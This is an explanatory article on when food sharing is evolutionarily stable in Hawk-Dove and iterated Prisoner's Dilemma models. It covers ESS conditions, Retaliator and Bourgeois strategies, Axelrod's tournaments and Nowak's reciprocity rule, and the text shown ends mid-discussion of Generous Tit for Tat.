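# When resource sharing is evolutionarily stable in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove games

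## What would it mean for sharing to be evolutionarily stable?

Evolutionary game theory studies how natural selection acts on behaviour when an animal's best action depends on what other animals do. Biologists borrowed the mathematics from game theory, which dealt with rational players. In the biological version, animals inherit their strategies rather than reasoning them out, and the strategies that yield more offspring become more common. Fights between members of the same species were among the field's first subjects.

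When two animals arrive at one item of food, they can divide it, one can withdraw and leave it to the other, or they can fight (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013, *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*). If the same two keep meeting, they may come to share every time, fight every time, or form a dominance relationship, in which one always takes the food and the other always gives way. Animals often avoid open fights. Broom and Křivan (2016), in *Biology and Evolutionary Games*, cite a count of 50 encounters between red deer stags, of which only 14 ended in a fight.

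### One table, two games

The Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, reduces such a meeting to two moves. An animal that plays Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down. An animal that plays Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. The food is worth 1, and C is the total cost of a fight, the winner's cost cW plus the loser's cost cL. The payoffs for two equally strong animals are as follows, with the first animal's payoff listed first.

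| | Second plays Dove | Second plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays Dove** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays Hawk** | 1, 0 | (1 − C)/2, (1 − C)/2 |

The lower right cell is an average, because equals each win half their fights. Together they gain one item and lose C, so each expects (1 − C)/2. A fighting pair therefore collects 1 − C in total, while a sharing pair and a pair in a dominance relationship each collect 1. Dominance wastes no more than sharing does, and the two differ only in how the item is divided.

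The payoffs stand for fitness, meaning an animal's expected number of offspring, which puts food and wounds on a single scale. The 1 represents the winner's advantage over the loser. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, pointed out that this advantage is the energy the loser must now use to find a second item like the first, not the energy in the food itself. The same wound therefore makes for a large C where food is easy to replace and a small C where it is hard to find.

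Now put the four payoffs in order. If C is 0.5, an animal gets 1 for taking everything, 0.5 for sharing, 0.25 for fighting and 0 for yielding. In general, whenever C lies between 0 and 1,

1 > 1/2 > (1 − C)/2 > 0,

and this is the order that defines the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and joint interest. Read Dove as "cooperate" and Hawk as "defect". Both animals do better if they share than if they fight, yet each does better with Hawk whatever the other does: against a Dove it gets 1 where it could have had 0.5, and against a Hawk it gets 0.25 where it could have had nothing.

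Raise C to 1.5 and the fight is worth −0.25. The last two payoffs change places:

1 > 1/2 > 0 > (1 − C)/2.

This is the Snowdrift game, also known as Chicken. Hawk is still the best response to Dove, but the best response to Hawk is now to yield. At C = 1, fighting back against Hawk and yielding both give a payoff of 0. *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2020) sets this tie aside as unlikely to occur in practice.

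So the Hawk-Dove table contains both games, and the harm from a fight determines which game two equally matched players are playing. Many accounts exclude one of the two cases by assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) assumes that the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the resource, since otherwise Hawk always beats Dove. *Evolutionary games on graphs* makes the same assumption and correctly calls the game mathematically equivalent to Snowdrift. A reader who sees only that version could easily think Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma are unrelated models.

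### Resisting invasion

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population follows it, no rare alternative can spread by natural selection. Maynard Smith credited the idea to Price, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

To make the idea exact, write E(M, S) for the payoff to an animal that plays M against an opponent that plays S. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative M one of two conditions holds:

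1. E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
2. E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

Under the first condition, a rare mutant dies out because it almost always meets the common strategy and does worse in those meetings than residents do. The second condition applies when mutants and residents do equally well against residents. Their success then depends on the rare meetings with mutants, so residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

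A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose two players of strategy A earn 2 each when they meet, and players in every other pairing earn 1 each. In a population of B players, everyone earns 1, including a lone A player, so selection doesn't act against A. If A reaches one per cent of the population, its players average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, while B players still earn 1, and A takes over. B is therefore not an ESS, even though no mutant does better against B than B does against itself.

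Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, noted that one can show a strategy to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives, so a mutant outside that set may still be able to invade. A game can also have several ESSs, and the one a population reaches then depends on its starting mix of strategies.

An ESS is a strategy, whereas sharing is the outcome when two animals both play Dove, and different strategies can lead to it. One is to always play Dove. Another is Tit for Tat, made famous by Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which starts with Dove and then copies the opponent's last move. In a population of Tit for Tat players everyone shares, so an observer could not tell them from animals that always play Dove until an opponent played Hawk.

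Such conditional strategies need repeated meetings. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that the same pair will meet again. With w = 0.9, a pair meets ten times on average, and an animal that shares in every round expects a total payoff of 10 × 1/2 = 5. The following figures are our own calculations from the payoff table, again with C = 0.5.

- An animal that always plays Hawk against Tit for Tat gets 1 in the first round and 0.25 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, 3.25 in all. That is less than 5, so it cannot invade.
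- An animal that always plays Dove against Tit for Tat gets 5, exactly what the residents get. Tit for Tat also gets 5 against it, and two such animals get 5 from each other.

The second case is a tie on both conditions. Selection neither removes the unconditional Doves nor favours them, so their numbers rise and fall by chance, which is called neutral drift. This drift matters because an animal that always plays Hawk earns 10 from an unconditional Dove. Once unconditional Doves make up more than about 26 per cent of the population, a rare Hawk averages more than 5 and invades, even though every animal was sharing before it appeared.

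*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) calls the same process neutral invasion, and adds that Tit for Tat may be at a disadvantage because it is a more sophisticated strategy than unconditional cooperation. Any such disadvantage, however small, would break the tie in favour of the unconditional Doves. Tit for Tat is therefore not strictly an ESS. Hall and colleagues use a looser standard, calling cooperative strategies of this kind evolutionarily stable except to invasion by other cooperative strategies. This standard is the useful one for a biologist who wants to know whether sharing can last against Hawks, although drift can gradually weaken the defence against them.

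### Unequal rivals

Real rivals are seldom equally matched, unlike the two animals considered so far. Biologists call an animal's fighting ability its resource-holding potential, or RHP. It includes size and weapons, and Maynard Smith and Parker also count circumstances such as a better position in a fight between insects. A rival's RHP can be hard to judge, because raised hair or feathers exaggerate an animal's size, as Grewal and colleagues observe, and because strength varies with health and feeding.

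What matters for the payoffs is the win probability p, the chance that the stronger animal wins a fight. One simple rule that Hall and colleagues suggest is to divide the stronger animal's RHP by the sum of the two, so that an animal with four times its rival's RHP wins 80 per cent of the time. The expected fight payoff is then

p(1 − cW) − (1 − p)cL for the stronger animal, and
(1 − p)(1 − cW) − p·cL for the weaker.

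Suppose that winning costs 0.1 and losing costs 0.4, which keeps C at 0.5. For equals, both expressions still give 0.25. For p = 0.8, they give 0.64 and −0.14. The stronger animal now expects more from a fight than from half the food, and the weaker does better with no food than with a fight. Although the costs haven't changed, the two animals now face different games, and neither game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

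### Splitting, taking turns and giving

In this literature, "sharing" covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the others.

In the Dove-Dove cell of Hall and colleagues' model, the two animals split the item, and "sharing" has that meaning from here on. This requires food that can be divided, an assumption that Grewal and colleagues state openly, and it treats half an item as worth half as much as a whole one. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, two displaying animals also average 1/2 each, but each has an equal chance of winning the *whole* item, so one of them gets nothing in any given contest. A classroom version from the College of the Holy Cross also subtracts 10 from each Dove's payoff for displaying, so with an item worth 50, two Doves expect 15 each instead of 25.

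When animals take turns, one plays Hawk and the other Dove, and next time they swap. Over a long run each averages 1/2 per round, the same as if they had split every item. The usual definition of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma excludes this by requiring mutual cooperation to have a higher payoff than the average of taking everything and yielding. In the Hawk-Dove table the two are equal, so the requirement is not met. Whoever takes first then has an advantage, because later rounds may never happen. With w = 0.9, an animal that alternates Hawk and Dove against a Tit for Tat player, starting with Hawk, expects 1/(1 − w²), or about 5.26, compared with 5 from splitting. Tit for Tat can therefore resist invasion by a permanent Hawk and still be invaded by an animal that alternates (again a calculation from the payoff table, using Broom and Křivan's formula for an alternating player).

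Giving away food already held is different again, because the contest for the item is over or never took place. Field biologists usually mean something like this by food sharing. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* defines it as the "tolerated transfer of a defensible item from one motivated individual to another". Usage still varies. According to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, some researchers exclude theft, while others include joint foraging and theft that the owner tolerates. Active giving is rare in apes. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* reports that it typically makes up 1 to 4 per cent of recorded food sharing in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Mostly the owner just lets another animal take some. In *Meat transfer patterns reflect the multi-level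 social system of Guinea baboons*, "passive sharing" means that a baboon takes meat from a carcass, or from the ground within two metres of it, while the owner is still feeding and neither animal shows aggression or submission. This looks much like a split, except that one animal had the carcass first.

The usual model of a gift involves no fight. The giver loses k and the receiver gains a larger benefit b. If both animals give, each gets b − k. If only one gives, it gets −k and the other gets b. If neither gives, both get 0. These payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't include C or p. Hall and colleagues cite vampire bats as a case of resource sharing without overt conflict, but the gift model fits the bats better than the Hawk-Dove table does, because a bat feeds a hungry roost-mate by regurgitating blood it has already swallowed.

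Research has largely divided along these lines. Models in which animals divide the resource unequally, including models of dominance, mostly descend from Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game, as Hall and colleagues note. Models of sharing and other forms of cooperation mostly descend from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as studied by Axelrod and later by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and his colleagues, often in the gift form. Neither game is a standard model of turn-taking, since the standard Prisoner's Dilemma rules out any gain from it and the single-round Hawk-Dove game has no second turn. A biologist's choice of framework therefore partly determines the outcome. But the two traditions overlap in one payoff table, which can be used to find the fighting costs, win probabilities and chances of meeting again at which a population of animals that split their food can keep out those that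 try to take it all.

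## Can sharing be stable when two animals meet only once?

If two animals will never meet again, neither can later reward the other for sharing or retaliate for an attack. Only something within the contest itself can deter an attack, and a plain Dove does nothing to deter one. In a population of Doves, every animal gets 1/2 from each contest. A lone Hawk gets 1, because all its opponents give way. Since it never has to fight, the cost of fighting, C, doesn't reduce its payoff, so Dove is never an ESS, however large C is.

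C does decide what the population becomes instead. When C is below 1, a Hawk among Hawks gets (1 − C)/2, which is more than the 0 a lone Dove would get there. Hawk is then an ESS and every meeting is a fight. When C is above 1, the lone Dove's 0 beats the Hawks' negative payoff, so each strategy can invade the other. Let h be the fraction of Hawks. The average payoffs are

Hawk: h(1 − C)/2 + (1 − h)
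Dove: (1 − h)/2

and they are equal at h = 1/C. With fewer Hawks than that, Hawks earn more than Doves and increase. With more, they earn less and decline. Maynard Smith and Parker derived the same figure for a population in which each animal plays Hawk with probability 1/C, so the mixture can exist between individuals or within them.

When C = 4, a quarter of the animals are Hawks. If they meet at random, 9/16 of meetings are between two Doves, which split the food peacefully. In another 6/16 a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and the remaining 1/16 are fights between Hawks. The peaceful splits are a by-product of this mixture, although a field biologist who watched the population might conclude that the species shares its food. Doves persist because Hawks injure one another, and nothing a Dove does protects its half. The average payoff is 3/8, less than the 1/2 that an all-Dove population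 would earn. Yet if someone removed every Hawk, the first new one would do better than the Doves, and Hawks would increase until they again made up a quarter of the population.

Fights stay this rare only if Doves settle contests with little effort. Geritz's (2011) lecture notes in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* include a version in which two Doves display for so long that the effort uses up everything they gain. With C = 4, Hawks then make up 40 per cent of the population and 16 per cent of meetings are fights, up from about 6 per cent. Geritz remarks that escalated fights are rarer in nature than such models suggest.

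### Fighting back within the same contest

That rarity was the original puzzle. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) describes male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks that crash antlers but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that restraint protects the species from injury. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce restraint, so they looked for a benefit to the individual.

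Their answer was a strategy called Retaliator, which behaves like a Dove unless the opponent attacks, and then fights back in the same contest. (Tit for Tat, by contrast, answers an attack at the next meeting.) A Retaliator gets 1/2 from a Dove or another Retaliator, and (1 − C)/2 from a Hawk. A lone Hawk among Retaliators also gets (1 − C)/2. This is less than 1/2 whenever C is above zero, so Hawks cannot invade even if fights are almost harmless. With C = 0.1, for example, the Hawk gets 0.45 and the Retaliators get 0.5. Attacking fails because a Retaliator does not retreat and leave the attacker the whole item. The attacker gets an even fight instead, which is worth C/2 less than a split.

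Retaliator has the same weakness as Tit for Tat: Doves earn exactly as much as the residents and can drift in. If Doves reach a fraction d of the population, a lone Hawk averages

d + (1 − d)(1 − C)/2,

and this exceeds 1/2 once d is greater than C/(1 + C). For C = 0.5 the threshold is a third of the population, and for C = 4 it is 80 per cent.

What happens after such an invasion also depends on C (again by our calculation from the payoff table). Against a Hawk, a Dove gets 0 and a Retaliator gets (1 − C)/2. If C is below 1, Retaliators do better than Doves as long as Hawks are present. The Doves decline, the Hawks have fewer opponents to exploit, and sharing returns. If C is above 1, Retaliators decline instead, because fighting back is worse than yielding. The population then settles into a mixture of Hawks and Doves that Retaliators cannot invade, so sharing does not return, even though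 a higher C makes Retaliators harder to displace in the first place.

All of this assumes that the victim of an attack can fight back on equal terms. Suppose instead that the first blow settles the contest with probability q. A lone Hawk then gets q + (1 − q)(1 − C)/2, and it invades once q exceeds C/(1 + C). This is the same threshold as before, because a Hawk gains as much from a victim that can't fight back as from a Dove. Retaliation therefore protects sharing only in species whose weapons act slowly enough for the victim to fight back.

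### The 1973 simulations and their corrections

Maynard Smith and Price tested Retaliator in a computer simulation. Two opponents of equal fighting ability took turns to make a harmless "conventional" move, make a dangerous one, or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then had to retreat. An animal gained 60 points for winning and up to 20 for the time saved by a short contest. It lost 100 points for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. No animal remembered earlier contests.

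Besides Hawk and Retaliator, the simulation included Mouse, Bully and Prober-Retaliator. Mouse was equivalent to Dove. Bully attacked first but backed down if the opponent kept fighting (later models use the name for an animal that attacks only weaker opponents). Prober-Retaliator was a Retaliator that occasionally attacked without provocation and kept attacking if the opponent did not retaliate. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. These are the average payoffs to the strategy named on the left.

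| | Against Hawk | Against Mouse | Against Retaliator | Against Bully | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

A population's column shows which strategies can invade it. Mice and Bullies both do better among Hawks than Hawks do, so Hawk is not an ESS here. Two Hawks lose 19.5 points each over an item worth 60, which corresponds to a C of about 1.65. In the Retaliator column, no strategy scores higher than Retaliator's own 29.0, although Mouse equals it. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS on this evidence, but it narrowly fails the strict definition because Retaliators and Mice also score the same against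 Mice.

Maynard Smith and Price noted that Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type when Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, because probing is advantageous only against an animal that won't retaliate. They added that young, old, sick or injured animals would behave like Mice whatever their genes, so a real population would always contain some. The same table implies that Bullies could invade the Retaliators at about 25 per cent Mice, and Hawks could invade at about 48 per cent. Maynard Smith and Price also found that raising the chance of injury per dangerous move from 10 to 90 per cent would make Hawk an ESS, because striking first would then be advantageous.

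When two simulated Retaliators meet, they display until one gives up and the other takes the whole item, so they don't share it. The simulation explains why animals hold back from serious fighting, but it supports conclusions about sharing only if we also assume that the food is divisible and that restrained rivals divide it.

The first correction came in 1975, when Gale and Eaves found that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also an ESS of this game, as Maynard Smith and Parker report. We confirmed this from the published payoffs. At about 58 per cent Hawks, both types average 20.4 points, while a Mouse would get 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. No animal in that population shares or even displays peacefully for long. Which of the two outcomes a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved, so of two species with the same weapons and food, one can be restrained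 and the other constantly aggressive.

Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, modelled how the population changes over time and found that Retaliator is only a weak attractor, a state that a population approaches but does not firmly hold. When he adjusted the game so that further small changes in the payoffs would not alter its behaviour, Retaliator became a proper attractor, but so did the mixture of Hawks and Bullies. He thought the mixture might be relevant to the evolution of pecking orders.

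Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, modelled how the frequencies of all five strategies change, using only the order of the payoffs. When the value of the item exceeds the harm from an injury, the population evolves towards Retaliator. Mice then increase by chance until Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators can invade, after which the population may return to Retaliator. This agrees with the simpler calculation above for C below 1. Retaliation can keep sharing common for long periods in such a population, but not indefinitely.

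### Letting the first arrival keep the food

Rivals can also avoid a fight without sharing, if they can see some difference between them. Suppose the first animal to reach the food is the owner and the other is the intruder, and each animal is the owner in half its contests. Arriving first doesn't make an animal stronger or the food more valuable. The Bourgeois strategy plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner keeps all the food and the intruder leaves, so each averages 1/2, the same as if they split every item.

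In a Bourgeois population, a mutant Hawk takes the food when it is the owner but has to fight when it is the intruder, so it averages (3 − C)/4. A mutant Dove averages 1/4 and a mutant Retaliator (2 − C)/4. With C = 4, these payoffs are −1/4, 1/4 and −1/2, all well below the 1/2 that Bourgeois animals average against each other. Doves can't drift in because they don't tie with Bourgeois, which makes Bourgeois more secure than Retaliator in this respect.

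The Bourgeois convention needs fights to be damaging, because when C is below 1 the Hawk's (3 − C)/4 is more than 1/2 and the convention collapses. Parker and Rubenstein state more generally, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, that a convention is stable only if the way an animal fights is damaging enough. Retaliator needs only C above 0, so it is the one peaceful strategy here that can keep Hawks out when C is below 1. When C is above 1, either Bourgeois or Retaliator can become established, and each keeps the other out, since a lone Bourgeois among Retaliators also averages only (2 − C)/4.

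The calculation does not favour owners over intruders. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the reverse rule, under which the intruder attacks and the owner leaves, is equally stable when ownership affects neither strength nor the value of the food. The rule that favours owners is much more common, but Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of the reverse rule in the social spider *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its refuge darts into a neighbour's web and the neighbour darts off into another, so a single intrusion can set off a series of moves.

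In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980), Reinhard Selten proved that an ESS cannot be mixed if two opponents always have different roles. Geritz gives a short proof for the case in which both animals know their roles. Suppose that intruders have an alternative move that does as well against owners as their usual one. A mutant that uses it when intruding, and otherwise behaves normally, does as well as the residents. Residents could eliminate the mutant only if they did better against mutants than mutants do against each other. But an intruder always meets an owner, and mutant owners act just like resident owners, so residents and mutants also do equally well against mutants. An ESS therefore cannot have an equally good alternative in either role, but a mixed strategy always has one, because an animal has reason to mix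 two moves only when they earn the same.

So the mixture with a quarter Hawks, with its many peaceful splits, is no longer stable once animals can respond to who came first. A Bourgeois mutant earns 3/8 in that population, like everyone else. But against a Bourgeois opponent, another Bourgeois earns 1/2 and a member of the mixture earns only 1/8, so Bourgeois spreads. Geritz also checked Dove in both roles and found that it is never an ESS, even when the roles reflect a difference in strength.

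Selten's theorem also covers animals that are unsure of their opponent's role, and in this case a limited amount of sharing can be stable. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* characterises the stable outcomes when roles don't affect payoffs. In these outcomes, each animal in effect receives a private cue to play Hawk or Dove and would do strictly worse by ignoring it. Suppose that two rivals never both receive a Hawk cue, and that both receive a Dove cue in a fraction x of meetings. An animal with a Dove cue can't tell whether its rival will split the food or attack, and the risk of a fight can deter it from playing Hawk. By our calculation, this works when x is below (C − 1)/(C + 1), which is 60 per cent of meetings at C = 4. Sharing is then part of a stable strategy, and no fights occur. It is hard to think of a natural cue that would coordinate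 strangers in this way, though, and an animal that could see its rival's cue would attack whenever that cue was Dove.

### Giving up half to keep half

In the Hawk-Dove game, both animals arrive with equal claims to the food, and the game ends with the contest. But often one animal is already eating when another arrives, and both will have to find more food afterwards. Hadjichrysanthou and Broom (2012) modelled this situation in *When should animals share food?*, where animals search for food and may also try to take it from others. An animal that finds another with food can challenge it or pass by. A challenged owner can defend the food, surrender it, or give up half.

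Every loss in the model is a loss of time, and the best strategy is the one that lets an animal get through food fastest. Animals are never injured, and a fight takes equally long for the winner and the loser. Two animals that share eat side by side without interruption, whereas an owner that wins a fight may face another challenger straight away. Sharing may slow down eating but never speeds it up. Animals don't recognise one another or remember past meetings, so no owner shares in the hope of a later favour.

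Let T be the average time an animal needs to find and finish an item when it starts with nothing, and U the time it needs when it already holds one. Let s be the time it takes to eat a shared half, f the average length of a fight, and a the chance that the attacker wins. The challenged owner's expected time to consume one whole item is then

- T if it surrenders the food,
- s + T/2 if it shares, since it must still find the other half,
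- f + aT + (1 − a)U if it fights.

In a population where everyone challenges and everyone shares, sharing is stable when s + T/2 is the smallest of the three times. Sharing beats surrender when s is less than T/2. If an undisturbed animal takes 3 minutes to eat an item and 2 minutes to find one, and challenges are rare, T is 5 minutes, so sharing is better than surrender if half an item takes less than 2.5 minutes to eat. Sharing beats fighting when fights are long or owners often lose them. Hadjichrysanthou and Broom found that scarce food and crowded populations also favour sharing, because both make it harder to start again with nothing.

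In this model, the stable way to share is to challenge every owner and give up half whenever challenged, a strategy Hadjichrysanthou and Broom call Attacking Sharer. Sharing when challenged but never challenging others is not an ESS under any conditions. If sharing is quick enough to be worth accepting, it is also worth demanding, and if it isn't, the owner does better to give up the whole resource.

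In their model, if two animals can eat a food item as efficiently together as one can alone, and attackers win at least half of fights, Attacking Sharer is the only ESS, whatever the values of the other parameters. If owners usually win, other outcomes are possible. For example, when owners win 80 per cent of fights and fights last half a minute, a population that never challenges but always defends is stable if animals find between 0.4 and 0.6 items a minute. Hadjichrysanthou and Broom call this strategy Retaliator, although owners who use it never share. Attacking Sharer can be stable under the same conditions, so which strategy persists again depends on the population's history.

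This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that sharers protect each other from further challengers. Hadjichrysanthou and Broom acknowledge that no data support this precisely, though they mention lions, which may share a kill with an approaching member of the pride and so defend it better against hyenas. The second is that an attacker must accept half when the owner offers it. It can't refuse and fight for the whole item, as a Hawk does against a Dove.

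This restriction makes no difference between evenly matched animals that lose no time by sharing, provided the owner would fight to keep its half. An attacker that refused the half would face the same even fight that the owner is avoiding, so it would do better to accept. But when attackers win nearly every fight and fights are short, they would often do better by refusing. In the example above, with challenges still rare, an attacker almost certain to win would need about 3 minutes plus the length of the fight to finish a whole item, compared with 4 minutes if it accepted half. So for strong attackers, the result that sharing is the only ESS whenever attackers win at least half their fights depends on not allowing them to fight for the whole item.

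## How do Axelrod's tournaments and Nowak's work explain sharing?

An animal that will meet the same rival again can answer an attack at the next meeting, and the prospect of that answer may be enough to make the rival share now. Most of the theory about this comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in a more general form than the Hawk-Dove table. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player that defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). Two cooperators get R each (the reward), and two defectors get P each (the punishment). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

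T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

The inequality 2R > T + S means that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the usual values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, steady cooperation earns each player 3 a round, while taking turns earns an average of 2.5. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game around 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

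### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod thought that existing research offered little help in playing the repeated game, so he invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play it against one another. Axelrod (1980) reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Total points determined the ranking. Two programs that always cooperated would each earn 600 points from their match, while two that always defected would each earn 200.

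Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the other player has done so. It won because it and its opponents usually both scored well. The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other entries averaged 401.

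Nice programs earned close to 600 points from one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other entries. Axelrod called two of those entries, Downing and Graaskamp, "kingmakers" because they largely determined that ranking. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against each. Six of the other seven nice programs earned between 158 and 309 against Downing.

For the second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants an analysis of the first. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported on 62 entries plus, again, a random program. Players no longer knew when a match would end. Under the rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so the continuation probability, w, was about 0.997. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Tit for Tat won again.

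Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four qualities. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates at once, so an opponent gains little by continuing to defect. It forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and its rule is clear enough for an opponent to recognise and adapt to.

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) tested how much Tit for Tat's success depended on the design of the first tournament, using the original scores to replay it in two stages. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final, repeating this for all 756,756 possible combinations. Tit for Tat won only 11 per cent of these replays, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 per cent. In their original matches with Tit for Tat, both had scored 600 to its 595, exactly the result when a program cooperates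 for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. Axelrod evidently still counted such programs as nice. Animals rarely know which meeting will be their last, so this advantage means little in biology. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of the replays, which supports niceness much more strongly than Tit for Tat in particular.

Rapoport and colleagues also object that most sports rank competitors by matches won, and by that measure Tit for Tat came last. Axelrod's measure, total score, is better for animals because natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal has in total. An animal that narrowly beats every rival in ruinous contests will leave fewer offspring than one that shares with most of them.

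### How often must two animals meet?

Winning a tournament does not show that a strategy can resist invasion. In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton worked out when Tit for Tat can do so.

Tit for Tat responds only to the opponent's last move, which keeps the number of cases small. If any departure from steady cooperation is profitable against it, then either defecting every time or alternating between defection and cooperation must be profitable too. A resident expects R/(1 − w) in total. It does at least as well as a permanent defector if

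R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

and at least as well as an alternator if

R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for Tat is stable in this sense when w is at least the larger of the two fractions. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three meetings per pair. At w = 0.6, a resident expects 7.5 points. A permanent defector would get only 6.5, but an alternator would get about 7.8 and could invade.

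The required w depends heavily on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues reprint a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, in which people cooperated in only about 27 per cent of choices. We calculate that both fractions are then 49/51, so Tit for Tat is stable only if pairs meet at least about 25 times on average. This kind of stability also allows other strategies to do as well as Tit for Tat, which makes it weaker than evolutionary stability.

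Martin Nowak's version uses the gift model, also known as the donation game, in which a giver loses k and a receiver gains b. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, describe it as the most basic model of reciprocity. Here T = b, R = b − k, P = 0 and S = −k, and both of Axelrod and Hamilton's fractions reduce to k/b. This gives the rule that Nowak stated in 2006: repeated meetings can lead to cooperation only if

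w > k/b.

If a gift is worth three times as much to the receiver as to the giver, sharing is stable only if the chance of another meeting is more than one in three. This rule resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, but with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. Hamilton's rule requires the relatedness of two animals to exceed k/b, the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain.

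When the rule holds, Tit for Tat can keep defectors out, but a population of defectors can also keep out a lone Tit for Tat player, because it gives once and gets nothing back. Tit for Tat increases only when its share of the population is above a threshold, which Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, gives as k(1 − w)/(w(b − k)). With b = 3, k = 1 and w = 0.9, this is about 5.6 per cent. A small group of neighbours or relatives who often meet one another could reach that level locally.

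Grim cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever. In some games, it is stable at a lower probability of meeting again, w, than Tit for Tat. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating cannot regain Grim's cooperation, so Grim is stable whenever w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the tournament payoffs, this means w must be at least 1/2.

### What happens after a mistake

So far, every player has carried out its strategy perfectly. But an animal may attack by accident, because it is unwell, or because it fails to recognise its partner. The consequences depend on the players' strategies. The table shows two pairs in which the first player defects by mistake in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

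| Round | Two Tit for Tat players | Two Pavlov players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

The Tit for Tat players keep punishing each other in turn. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a very long game, even rare mistakes lower the average to 2.25, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins. Something similar happened in the first tournament when Tit for Tat played Joss, which mostly copied its opponent but sometimes defected without provocation. Joss scored 230 points and Tit for Tat 225, when steady cooperation would have given each of them 600. Grim players do even worse, because a single mistake ends their cooperation permanently. If each player errs in 1 per cent of moves, this happens after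 about 50 rounds on average.

Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied two remedies. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. A high q ends feuds quickly but also makes defection cheaper. In the gift game, a player that withholds one gift saves k. At the next meeting, its chance of receiving a gift is lower by 1 − q, which costs it wb(1 − q) on average. Defection does not pay as long as this loss is at least k, so the most generous safe value is

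q = 1 − k/(wb).

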